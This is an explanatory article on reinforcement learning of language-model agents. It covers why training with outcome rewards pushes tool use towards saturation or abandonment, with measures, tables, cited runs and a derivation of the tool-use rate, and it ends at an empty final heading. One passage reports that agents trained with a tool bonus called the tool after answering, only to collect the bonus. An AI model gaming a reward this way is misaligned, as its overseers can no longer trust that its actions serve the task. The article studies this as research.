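# Collapse to near-constant tool use in reinforcement learning of language-model agents, and what it means for exploration

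## What does it mean for an agent to collapse onto tool calls?

A language-model agent is a language model that can use external tools, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, by writing requests in its output. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task several times, a program scores the attempts, and an update to the model's weights makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Early in training, an agent may answer some questions in plain text and call a tool for others. In some runs, the agent ends up calling a tool on almost every task, while in others it ends up making almost no calls. Researchers have used the word "collapse" for both outcomes, and also for runs in which the output becomes incoherent.

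Constant tool use can be appropriate. For example, an agent that reports today's share prices should look them up every time. But constant tool use can also limit exploration, in which an agent tries actions whose value it does not yet know. If an agent stops answering in text early in training, later training provides no evidence about how well text answers would have done.

### How a model calls a tool

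A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it draws one. Reinforcement learning has a general name for such a rule. It is a policy, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, defines as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model the state $s$ is the text so far and the action is the next token, and the probability of a whole passage $a$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

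$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s, a_{<t})$$

A tool call is also text that the model writes. The developer lists the available tools, with their names and arguments, in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's question. To make a call, the model writes the tool's name and fills in the arguments. One example in Lambert's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* calls a movie-search function with the title "Star Wars". Special control tokens, which mark structure, usually enclose the call. A program outside the model, the orchestrator, scans the output for calls, runs the tool and appends the result to the model's context. The model then continues writing. When a turn contains no call, the loop ends and the orchestrator returns the text to the user. Lambert shows this loop in a dozen lines of code. During training, developers normally mask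 the tool's output so that the model does not learn to predict it.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and final answer. At each turn, the model can either call a tool or write text for the user. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) puts both in a single action space, and its tasks can require several of each to complete the user's request.

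In other set-ups, the model chooses between just two markers. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) trains models on mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. Its prompt tells the model to reason first and then either open a block of code or open a final answer, for at most six turns. The prompt also marks the code option as recommended and orders the model to run code at least once before answering. A high rate of tool use under such a prompt may result as much from following these instructions as from training on the reward.

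The fork has no machinery of its own inside the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO*, who study when a model should run the code it has written, start from the observation that the token which triggers execution is a token like any other. If the model gives that token the score $\beta_0$ and the rest of the vocabulary the scores $\beta_1$ to $\beta_V$, the probability of execution is

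$$\frac{e^{\beta_0}}{\sum_{s=0}^{V} e^{\beta_s}}$$

Wang and colleagues read this as an implicit hierarchy of two choices, whether to execute and, if not, which token to write instead. Because the probabilities add up to one, raising the probability of the execution token lowers the total probability of the alternatives.

### Outcome rewards and GRPO

The simplest way to score a rollout is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer or end state is correct. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, however the agent got there. Most of the training runs that bear on tool use combine such a reward with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, or with a close variant. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same task and compares them with each other. Rollout $i$, with reward $r_i$, receives the advantage

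$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the size of the group. A positive advantage makes the rollout's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* uses groups of eight rollouts. Suppose that five rollouts call Python and four of those are right, while three answer directly and one of those is right. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one gets −1.29. Standard GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to every token the model wrote in it, so the marker that opens a tool call gets the same credit as a comma. Across the group, the advantages for calling Python add up to 4 × 0.77 − 1.29 ≈ +1.81 and those for answering directly add up to −1.81, so the next group will probably contain more calls.

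The formula gives no signal about the task when all eight rollouts are right or all eight are wrong, because every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero in these groups, so implementations need a small floor under it to avoid dividing by zero. *OR Else* (2026) includes this floor in the formula. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to lopsided groups, a bias that Lambert discusses. A lone success among eight gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1 for each success in an evenly split group. Training can therefore strongly reinforce a rare kind of rollout, but only if it is sampled and succeeds.

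### Entropy, and where it sits in a turn

Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are. For options with probabilities $p_j$ it is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

in units called nats. A certain choice has an entropy of zero. For a two-way choice between a tool and text, even odds give 0.693 nats, odds of 90 to 10 give 0.325, and odds of 99 to 1 give 0.056. An agent that moves from the first of these to the last has lost more than nine tenths of the entropy in that decision.

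A turn involves more than that decision, however. The model usually writes some reasoning $z$, then commits to a tool or to text (call this the mode, $m$), and then, if it has opened a call, names a tool $k$ and writes arguments $u$. If it has chosen text, it writes an answer $y$. The chain rule of information theory splits the entropy of the whole turn accordingly:

$$H = H(z) + H(m \mid z) + P(\text{tool})\,\big[H(k \mid z, \text{tool}) + H(u \mid z, k)\big] + P(\text{text})\,H(y \mid z, \text{text})$$

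These terms can change independently. *Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) defines a tool action as a pair of tool type and arguments, but its agent has only one tool, which crops and enlarges part of an image. The agent's choice of tool therefore has zero entropy throughout training, and its calls vary only in which image they crop and where. A Python interpreter is a more extreme case, since the argument can be any program. An agent that has come to call Python every time has lost the entropy in $m$ but may still have a great deal in $u$.

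Because the entropy at the marker is conditioned on $z$, it can be low at any rate of tool use. Suppose that half of an agent's reasoning passages end in a plan to compute something and half end with an answer, and that the agent then opens the matching marker 99 times in 100. It calls a tool in half its rollouts, but the entropy at the marker is only 0.056 nats because the reasoning has almost determined the choice. A researcher who wants to know whether an agent still tries both options therefore also has to count how many rollouts call a tool.

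Most training logs do not separately track the choice between calling a tool and answering. The usual "policy entropy", which *No Free Lunch* (2025) defines in full, averages the entropy of every token over each response, then over the dataset, so a single decision barely affects it. *PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) built sets of example rollouts for training and counted an average of 623 reasoning tokens before each call in one set and 161 in another. Suppose 623 tokens of reasoning, with an average entropy of 0.30 nats, are followed by one token that opens either a call or an answer. If that last choice goes from even odds to 99 to 1, the average over all 624 tokens falls from 0.3006 to 0.2996, which is too small a change to notice on a training curve.

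Average token entropy can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent's choice between calling a tool and answering in text. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) found that token entropy rises sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after a tool returns, so a shift from text answers to tool calls might raise the average even as the agent becomes more certain to call a tool.

### Four measures of tool use

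Papers report several quantities as "tool use", and they can point in opposite directions within one training run.

The tool-use rate is the share of rollouts that contain at least one tool call, but papers differ on what counts as a call. Kim and colleagues count a rollout if it contains the marker that triggers a tool. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a study of models that must answer in a fixed format, counts only requests that successfully start a call, and warns that this rate measures whether a model calls tools, not how well. A model that always writes the marker but never successfully starts a call would score 100% under the first definition and 0% under the second.

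The number of calls per rollout is a different quantity, and its average can rise while overall tool use falls if it counts only rollouts that used a tool. This happened in one of the runs by Hu and colleagues, which gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, an image-zoom tool and a Python interpreter. The model first learned to imitate examples with four or more calls each, then went through reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers only. During reinforcement learning, its tool-use rate on test questions fell from 50.6% to 5.4%, while the average number of calls among rollouts that used a tool rose from 5.6 to 6.3. The average over all rollouts, which is the product of the two, fell from about 2.8 calls to 0.3. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring agents on reasoning tasks, also cautions that a high share of tool use can come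 from a single long rollout.

The share of valid calls, meaning the fraction of attempted calls that work, can be high even when an agent has almost stopped using its tool. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* compares two training methods over 100 steps on the same mathematics problems, using the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a Python tool and a reward for correct answers. Under ReTool, an earlier method, only 1.5% of rollouts called Python, but 79% of the calls ran successfully. Under the paper's own method, 76% of rollouts called Python and 86% of the calls ran successfully. Accuracy during training was almost the same, at 49% under ReTool and 48% under the paper's method. The share of valid calls can also fall without a fall in tool use. In the same paper's runs with a 3-billion-parameter model and a standard form of GRPO, the share declined while the tool-use rate held roughly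 steady.

"Valid" has no fixed meaning either, because a call can have the right format and still crash, or run and return something useless. But the share of valid calls provides information that call counts lack. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025), agents that reasoned at length and called tools less often succeeded in more than 70% of their calls and solved more tasks than agents that called tools quickly and frequently.

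Finally, collapse can affect the variety of calls. *MLToolBench* (2026) gives agents a set of diagnostic tools for developing machine-learning programs. After training with an outcome reward alone, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, made nine diagnostic calls per task on average and used two distinct tools. After training with an additional reward for individual turns, it made eleven calls and used eight distinct tools. The number of calls hardly distinguishes the two agents. Counting distinct tools, however, misses variety in the arguments, which is the only variety possible for an agent with one tool.

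### Three events with one name

Tool saturation is a tool-use rate close to 100%. At least three different events can produce it, so we can't tell from the rate alone whether anything has gone wrong.

Near-constant tool use can be justified convergence. If tasks need a tool, a good policy calls it every time, so *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* treats a tool-call rate of about 1 as ideal for such tasks. The entropy of the choice between tool and text should then fall to nearly zero, because an agent that kept answering in text just to vary its behavior would be wrong more often.

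Premature convergence, in which the policy becomes certain before it has found the best behaviour, looks the same from outside. This is what researchers usually mean by entropy collapse. GRPO makes it hard to undo because it compares rollouts within a group. If an agent calls a tool in 99% of its rollouts on a task, a group of eight contains a text answer only about 8% of the time, and in the other groups the advantages only compare tool rollouts with one another. *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely instance, which it calls "tool abuse": agents trained by reinforcement learning overuse tools even on questions they could solve by reasoning alone. Its method places tool-free rollouts in every group and penalises redundant calls mainly on easier questions. Compared with GRPO, this cut the average number of calls by 18% to 25% and improved average performance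 by 7% to 10%. Some of the calls were evidently unnecessary, but it is less clear how much of the gain comes from dropping them, since the method also changes how training weights individual tokens.

Whether convergence on tool use is justified or premature depends on how well the agent would do on the same tasks without tool calls if it still practised answering that way. Neither the tool-use rate nor the entropy measures this.

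The remaining event is structural collapse, a breakdown of the model's output. Hao and colleagues observed it in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which drifted during training towards writing the marker that opens a tool call and then the marker that ends the turn, with nothing in between. The output of such a policy is highly predictable, and counting opening markers would wrongly suggest that it uses tools often.

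Several authors use "collapse" for the opposite of saturation. Kim and colleagues use "tool-use collapse" to mean tool abandonment, in which the tool-use rate falls towards zero. They trained Mini-o3, an image-reading agent built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, on questions about three-dimensional space with a reward for correct answers. Its tool-use rate fell from around 20% to about 2% within 80 training steps, while its accuracy improved. Hu and colleagues likewise write that tool use "collapses" in the run that ended at 5.4%. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical research questions for agents, reports a "zero-tool collapse rate", the share of questions that an agent answers from memory without calling a tool.

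Kim and colleagues also produced saturation, starting from the same agent and questions. When they added a bonus for correct answers reached with the zoom tool, the agent began calling the tool constantly, but its accuracy improved only marginally.

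## How often do trained agents call tools, and do the calls help?

Agents trained with a reward for correct answers have reached both extremes of tool use. Most agents that solve competition mathematics with a Python interpreter came to write code in 80% to 98% of their responses, while most that answer questions about images cut their calls to a small fraction of the starting level. Accuracy rose in both groups, so rising accuracy during training doesn't show that the calls are useful.

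### Mathematics with a Python interpreter

Three projects from spring 2025 recorded large rises in code use. In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math base models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which had learned to predict text but had not been further trained to follow instructions. The prompt asked for a mix of reasoning and programs, and the software ran at most one program per response. They trained the models with GRPO, using a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 steps.

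That share includes programs that never ran because the response had already used its one call, and programs that the model wrote after giving its answer. But the fraction of code that ran successfully and the fraction that came before the answer also rose, so more of the code could affect the result. The 7B agent scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning without the interpreter scored 14 points lower.

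*Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) applied a similar method, ZeroTIR, to general-purpose Qwen2.5 base models. The share of responses with code first dipped and then rose, ending at 89% for the 7B agent on competition tests. The number of calls often settled between one and two per response. More than 90% of the correct responses that used code ran it only once, even when the software allowed more.

The same paper's results suggest the interpreter helped mainly on hard problems. With up to 20 calls allowed, the 7B agent scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 and 26.7% on AIME 2025. A model trained on the same problems with the same algorithm, but without tools, scored 16.7% and 10.0%. On MATH500, a set of 500 easier problems, the agent with tools scored 80.2% and the one without scored 82.2%.

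Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, started from an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on worked solutions in which code replaced manual calculation, then applied reinforcement learning with the same reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones. By the end of training, nearly 98% of its responses to AIME problems contained code. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 40.9% after fine-tuning to 67.0% after 400 steps of reinforcement learning, whereas training on text alone reached 40.0% after 1,080 steps.

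By the end of training, the agent wrote code in almost every response, but its programs served a wider range of purposes than before. They were also almost five times as long and came earlier in the response.

On *Countdown*, an arithmetic puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) found a smaller change after fine-tuning on tool use. Reinforcement learning raised the average number of working calls per rollout from below one to about one, and accuracy improved.

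However, training on mathematics with Python does not always lead to near-constant tool use. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* applied ReTool to the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the agent increasingly answered without tools. Its accuracy still improved during training, but an agent trained with the paper's own method kept calling Python and did better on held-out tests.

Small models can also end up hardly using tools. *Agent RL Scaling Law* includes three runs with a 1.5B base model that differ only in how many calls the software allowed. With a limit of two, the agent scored 0.07 on the paper's measure of code use, which appears to count pieces of code per response, and its average accuracy was 10.3%, compared with 10.6% for a version without tools. With a limit of four, code use was 2.16 and accuracy 16.3%. With a limit of 20, they were 4.09 and 17.2%. Each setting appears to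 be a single run, so chance may have played a part, but neither model size nor the reward can explain the difference.

### Questions about images

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThinkIMG*, trained the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct to answer questions about charts. Its tools could read text, mark points, draw lines and magnify parts of a chart. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 2,942 examples, half with tool calls and half with reasoning in text only. They then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO, using a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Within 300 steps, calls fell from about 0.63 per question to between 0.10 and 0.12. Test accuracy rose from 45.7% after fine-tuning to 59.4% after reinforcement learning.

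Su and colleagues interpret the fall as efficiency, with the agent learning to save its tools for questions where they clearly help. In support of this, the agent scored 7.8 points higher than a version trained without visual feedback from tools, which scored 51.6%. But at 0.12 calls per question, the agent can have used a tool on at most 12% of questions. If the rate was similar on the test, the calls would have had to turn nearly two thirds of those questions from wrong to right to explain the whole gap. It seems more likely that some of the benefit came from tool use earlier in training, or from another difference between the two runs.

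Kim and colleagues tested the value of early tool use in their image-reading agent, whose tool-use rate fell from around 20% to about 2%. They trained an otherwise identical agent without the zoom tool. It reached 58.1%, 1.1 points below the agent with the tool. They suggest that the early calls gave the model useful experience that carried over to answers without tools. The gap is small enough that random differences between training runs might also explain it. In either case, access to the tool added little on these questions.

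*AdaTooler-V* (2025), which covers images and videos, reports another fall in tool use after fine-tuning, citing a drop in average response length as a sign of fewer calls. Accuracy rose from about 0.60 to 0.70 during the fall. The paper explains that fine-tuning had taught the model to call tools when instructed, but many of the images were simple enough that it could answer without them.

Response length does not reliably indicate how often an agent uses tools. In ReTool, responses shrank from about 10,000 to 6,000 tokens while code use rose, because short programs replaced long calculations. In OpenThinkIMG, responses grew from about 66 to 85 tokens while tool calls fell.

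### How the reward can set the call rate

Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an image-reading agent can also learn to call tools often. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct tools to zoom, rotate, flip and draw on images, and compared three ways of training it with GRPO:

- With a reward for correct answers in the right format, the agent stayed near one call per question.
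- With an added bonus for correct answers that involved a tool, it called tools only slightly more often.
- With an earlier training stage that rewarded accurate tool use, such as zooming in on the right region, it made three to five calls per question. It kept doing so in the second stage, where only the answer and its format earned a reward.

The extra calls helped most when the image was hard to read without them. On documents that the researchers had rotated or flipped, the three agents scored 62.6%, 71.1% and 77.3%. On questions about tables, they scored 70.6%, 68.3% and 70.2%, so the agent that made the most calls did no better than the one that made the fewest. The two-stage agent's extra stage of training may account for part of its advantage on documents.

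Even on the documents, more calls did not always mean better results. The agent made 6.98 calls per question and scored 67.1% when the first stage mixed upright pages with rotated ones, but made 4.26 calls and scored 79.4% when that stage used only rotated and flipped pages. Dong and colleagues also found that agents trained with the bonus often answered before calling a tool, so the call earned the bonus but could not have informed the answer.

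### Tasks that require tools

Even when a task requires tools, the agent's mix of tools can still change. In *ContextPilot*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about documents much longer than the 32,000 tokens it could process at once. Inputs in one test averaged 552,000 tokens. The agent had 17 tools for searching the text, planning, keeping notes and memories, and removing or shortening old material. They first fine-tuned the model on examples from a stronger one, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct and well-formatted answers and penalise invalid calls and overlong contexts.

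At first, about half of all calls retrieved information. That share gradually fell as the agent used planning, memory and context-clearing tools more. Average accuracy over four tests rose from 65.8% to 69.4%. An agent can therefore use tools heavily while broadening the mix of tools it uses. However, the training method sampled extra continuations after influential context-management calls, so a plain outcome reward might not have the same effect.

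Pan and colleagues also found that giving tools to a model without this training could lower its score. Untrained Qwen3-8B averaged 27.6% with the tools, compared with 45.9% when it read up to 128,000 tokens directly. A far larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, improved from 80.6% to 87.2% with the tools, without extra training.

### Do tools help when a model can already answer?

A fair test of whether tool calls help gives the same model the same questions with and without tools. Comparing an agent's accuracy on questions where it called a tool with its accuracy on the rest does not measure the benefit because, as Hu and colleagues explain, agents may choose to call tools on different kinds of questions from those they answer without tools.

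In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models with and without a Python interpreter. They define tool overuse as calling a tool when the model could answer correctly from its own knowledge, or when the call provides no new information. Each model first attempted every question eight times without tools. If it was right at least half the time, the question counted as simple for that model, and otherwise as complex. The model then made eight more attempts with the interpreter available. The table gives the results on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 grade-school word problems.

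| Models | Accuracy on simple questions, without → with tools | Calls per simple question | Accuracy on complex questions, without → with tools | Calls per complex question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six leading models, run through an API | 93.2% → 86.4% | 0.53 | 16.4% → 46.0% | 0.58 |
| Four agents trained by reinforcement learning to use Python | 93.2% → 89.9% | 1.42 | 18.3% → 29.1% | 1.57 |
| Six open models | 95.8% → 81.3% | 0.86 | 14.1% → 15.6% | 0.93 |

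On average, all three groups did worse with tools on simple questions and better on complex ones. Yet they called the interpreter almost as often on simple questions as on complex ones.

Part of this contrast comes from how the questions were sorted. Chance can decide which group a question falls into if a model gets it right about half the time. Eight fresh attempts without tools would therefore probably score a little lower on the simple questions and a little higher on the complex ones. Combining the two groups, weighted by their number of questions, removes this effect. Accuracy over the whole test still fell with tools, from 96.1% to 94.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 94.9% to 88.8% for ReTool-32B.

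However, the calls may not have caused all of the loss. GPT-5.2 lost 4.3 points on simple questions but made only 0.10 calls per question, and GLM-4.6 lost 5.0 points with only 0.09 calls per question. For the calls alone to explain these losses, roughly half of them would have had to turn a right answer into a wrong one. Offering a tool also changes the prompt, which may have lowered accuracy too. Zeng and colleagues instead attribute the loss to the extra text that calls add to the model's context.

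Some of the gains on complex questions are also doubtful. Claude Haiku 4.5 got only about 36% of GSM8K right without tools, which is implausibly low for a model of its kind on grade-school arithmetic. The cause seems more likely to be a problem with the format of its answers than a lack of ability.

Tools raised the score of SimpleTIR-7B, one of the four agents trained by reinforcement learning, even on simple questions, from 89.9% to 96.9%. Its training discards rollouts that contain an empty turn, and Zeng and colleagues credit this with suppressing useless calls. SimpleTIR-7B was also the weakest of the four without tools, so it had the most room to improve.

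An agent that uses tools almost all the time on one kind of task may not do so on another. The ZeroTIR agent used code in 89% of its responses to competition problems in the original paper. Here it made 0.21 calls per simple GSM8K question, so it used the interpreter on at most about a fifth of them.

Zeng and colleagues measured each model's knowledge more finely by having it attempt each question 1,024 times without tools. Tools helped Qwen3-8B most on questions it got right in 20% to 40% of these attempts, and did harm on those it got right more than about 80% of the time. Yet the model averaged 2.2 calls on questions it almost always got right without them, and often made no call on questions it almost always got wrong. The researchers call this a "knowledge epistemic illusion", meaning that the model misjudges its own knowledge.

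Call rates depend heavily on the set-up. In the comparison of 16 models, the same Qwen3-8B made 0.56 calls per simple question, about a quarter of the rate found here.

### Calls that serve no purpose

Unnecessary calls may have causes other than a model misjudging what it knows. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a study of when models should use tools, GPT-5.5 often called a calculator for multiplication problems after reporting that it did not need one.

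Unnecessary calls did little harm to accuracy in that experiment, except in a Llama 3.2 model, which turned 166 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected none. For four of the models, the calculator corrected nearly every wrong answer and almost never made a right one wrong. Most models called it more often than they needed to, which used extra time and computation.

Another paper with the same main title, *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), looks for the source of over-calling inside the model. It identifies internal features that predict whether the model will call a tool. It also finds that the decision includes a constant push towards calling, however strongly those features respond to the question. Counteracting that push reduced unnecessary calls while preserving valid ones.

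Prompt instructions are a poor way to cut only the unnecessary tool calls. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that models made between 2,100 and 4,400 calls over 2,250 tasks by default. Telling them to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. Stronger discouragement reduced calls on both easy and hard tasks, and accuracy fell more per call avoided on the hard ones.

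Models also call tools that have nothing to do with the question. Zeng and colleagues measured this with part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, in which none of the available tools is relevant, so the model should make no call. The leading models responded correctly 80.2% of the time and the open models 62.5%. Over-calling is thus common in released models, not only in agents trained to use a particular tool.

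### Does reinforcement learning add unnecessary calls?

Zeng and colleagues argue that rewarding only correct answers makes tool overuse worse. They note that the agents trained by reinforcement learning made 65% more calls on simple GSM8K questions than the open models did. But the two groups contain different models with different training, and one agent, ReTool-32B, accounts for nearly all of the difference. It made 3.09 calls per question, while the other three agents in its group averaged 0.87, almost the same as the open models' 0.86.

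Their training curves are better evidence. They followed the ReTool recipe with Qwen2.5-Instruct models of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, fine-tuning each on examples and then training it on mathematics problems with a variant of GRPO. The software allowed up to 16 calls. On AIME problems, the 7B model's calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem during training, and the 3B model's calls also rose quickly.

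The trained models consistently made more calls than tool@1024, a bound used to judge how many calls were reasonable. The bound is the largest number of calls the fine-tuned model needed to reach a correct answer on each problem, averaged over problems.

The number of useful calls can exceed the bound, because the bound comes from the model before reinforcement learning. A better agent may solve harder problems with longer sequences of calls that the earlier model never completed. Accuracy rose as the number of calls increased. The untrained 7B model scored 10.4% on AIME 2024 with 1.4 calls per problem, and the trained one scored 40.0% with 4.5.

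The effect also depended on question difficulty. Training with the outcome reward raised the 32B model's calls per problem from 1.4 to 3.2 on AIME 2024 but lowered them from 1.0 to 0.5 on the easier GSM8K. The 7B model's calls rose on both.

### Two ways to reduce calls

Zeng and colleagues tested whether agents could make fewer calls without losing accuracy. They first continued reinforcement learning with a penalty of 0.05 per call on correct answers. A correct answer earned 1 with no calls and 0.2 with the maximum of 16. A wrong answer still earned −1, so an agent could not increase its reward by giving up a correct answer to save calls. They also sampled 32 rollouts per problem to make it more likely that each group contained a correct answer with few calls.

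The second remedy was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. Each pair matched a solution that used few tool calls, such as none or one, with a solution that used many, and the problems came from the GSM8K training set.

The table gives accuracy on each test, with the average number of calls per question in brackets.

| Model and training | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
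|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, outcome reward | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with call penalty | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| Qwen2.5-32B, outcome reward | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with call penalty | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) |
| Qwen3-8B, before preference training | 86.1% (2.2) | 43.3% (1.9) | 26.7% (1.2) |
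| Qwen3-8B, after preference training | 89.6% (1.6) | 33.3% (1.4) | 33.3% (1.5) |
| ReTool-32B, before preference training | 87.3% (2.5) | 50.0% (3.1) | 36.7% (3.1) |
| ReTool-32B, after preference training | 94.2% (0.5) | 53.3% (1.2) | 43.3% (2.5) |

The penalty cut calls by about half or more on every test, with little overall change in accuracy. This is stronger evidence of waste than the tool@1024 bound, because it shows agents could do about as well with far fewer calls. On AIME 2025, for instance, the 7B agent went from 8.6 calls to 2.5 and scored slightly higher.

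The 7B agent dropped 4.2 points on AIME 2024, and Qwen3-8B dropped 10 points on the same test after preference training. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so 10 points is three problems, and the gains on these tests are as uncertain as the losses. Preference training used only grade-school problems, which may explain why it helped Qwen3-8B less consistently on competition problems. ReTool-32B improved on all three tests.

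### Which conditions go with saturation and which with abandonment?

The runs below all used a reward based on correct answers, without any payment for calling tools.

| Run | Model | Task and tools | Training before reinforcement learning | Change in tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math base, 1.5B and 7B | Competition mathematics, Python | None on tool use | 40% → 80% of responses |
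| *Agent RL Scaling Law* | Qwen2.5 base, 7B | Competition mathematics, Python | None on tool use | Dip, then rise to 89% of responses |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Competition mathematics, Python | Examples with code | Rise to nearly 98% of responses |
| Su and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct | Charts, several image tools | Examples with and without tools | 0.63 → 0.10–0.12 calls per question |
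| Kim and colleagues | Mini-o3, 7B | Three-dimensional space, zoom | Already an agent with a zoom tool | 20% → 2% of rollouts |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | Images, zoom and Python | Examples with four or more calls | 50.6% → 5.4% of test questions |

Neither the reward nor earlier practice with tools can by itself determine whether tool use rises or falls. The reward is essentially the same throughout, and earlier practice came before both the rise in ReTool and the fall that Hu and colleagues recorded.

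Differences in task and tool fit the outcomes better. Saturation occurred on hard calculations, where agents with Python beat agents without it by 14 to 33 points on AIME 2024. Abandonment occurred on images that the model could often interpret without help, and in the run by Kim and colleagues, an agent that never had the tool did almost as well. The chart results in OpenThinkIMG fit this pattern less well, because training with tools brought a gain of almost 8 points even though the agent had nearly stopped calling them. The 1.5B agents that stopped using Python are another exception, which suggests that a tool's potential value matters little if the model cannot yet use it well.

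These comparisons cannot separate the effect of the task from the effects of other factors that vary with it. The saturated agents are all text models with a Python interpreter, often with prompts that ask for code, while the agents that abandoned their tools are all vision-language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. None of these runs varies how much a tool helps with the model, prompt and type of task held fixed.

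## Why does rewarding correct answers change how often tools are called?

An outcome reward gives no credit for a tool call itself. It can still change the tool-use rate, because rollouts that call a tool may succeed more or less often than rollouts that answer directly, and training makes the more successful kind more likely. Hu and colleagues expressed this idea as an equation. They also trained three agents with the same model, tools, questions and reward, which differed only in the example rollouts they had imitated beforehand. The equation predicts well which agents would stop using tools, but it greatly underestimates how far tool use fell.

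### An equation for the tool-use rate

Consider a single question. Let $I$ be the probability that a rollout calls at least one tool, $C$ the success rate of rollouts that do, and $D$ the success rate of the tool-free branch, the rollouts that answer in text alone. The overall success rate is then

$$A = IC + (1-I)D$$

Hu and colleagues assume an idealised form of training. At each small step, the new policy maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. Under this rule, the probability $p$ of each possible rollout changes at the rate

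$$\frac{dp}{dt} = (R - A)\,p$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for a wrong one, and $t$ is training time. Adding up these changes over all rollouts that call a tool gives $dI/dt = I(C-A)$. Substituting the expression for $A$ gives the equation for the tool-use rate:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)(C-D)$$

The sign of $C-D$ determines whether tool use on a question rises or falls. It rises if rollouts with tools succeed more often than rollouts without them, and falls if they succeed less often. If the two success rates are equal, tool use stays the same, so an outcome reward does not remove calls that neither help nor hurt.

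The factor $I(1-I)$ affects how fast the tool-use rate changes. It is largest, at 0.25, when the agent calls a tool in half its rollouts. At a tool-use rate of 99% it is 0.0099, so the same gap in success changes the rate about 25 times more slowly. At 0% or 100% it is zero, because training cannot compare two kinds of rollout if one of them never occurs.

GRPO differs from this ideal in several ways. One is that it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. All rollouts for a question share that standard deviation, so with a large enough group the division changes the speed of training on that question but not the final result.

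### Where does the rate settle?

In the idealised model, an advantage for tools need not lead to saturation, because $C$ and $D$ also change during training. Training makes wrong rollouts less likely in both branches, so both success rates climb towards 100% and the gap between them closes.

The final rate follows from the same idealised equation. Relative to a wrong rollout, the probability of a correct one grows as $e^t$. If the subscript 0 marks values at the start of training, the tool-use rate at time $t$ is

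$$I(t) = \frac{I_0 C_0 e^{t} + I_0(1-C_0)}{A_0 e^{t} + 1 - A_0}$$

As $t$ grows, the terms with $e^t$ dominate, and the rate tends to

$$I_\infty = \frac{I_0 C_0}{A_0}$$

The tool-use rate tends to the share of initially correct rollouts that used a tool. Suppose an agent starts by calling a tool in half of its rollouts, and succeeds in 70% of rollouts with a tool and 50% of those without. Then 60% of all rollouts are correct, and 35% are correct and used a tool, so the tool-use rate tends to 0.35/0.6, or about 58%. A 20-point advantage in success rate therefore raises tool use by only about 8 points.

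Equivalently, training multiplies the odds of using a tool by $C_0/D_0$, which is 1.4 in this example. The final rate of tool use therefore depends heavily on the starting rate. With the same success rates, an agent that starts by using tools 10% of the time ends at about 13%, and one that starts at 90% ends at about 93%.

### What pushes the rate to an extreme?

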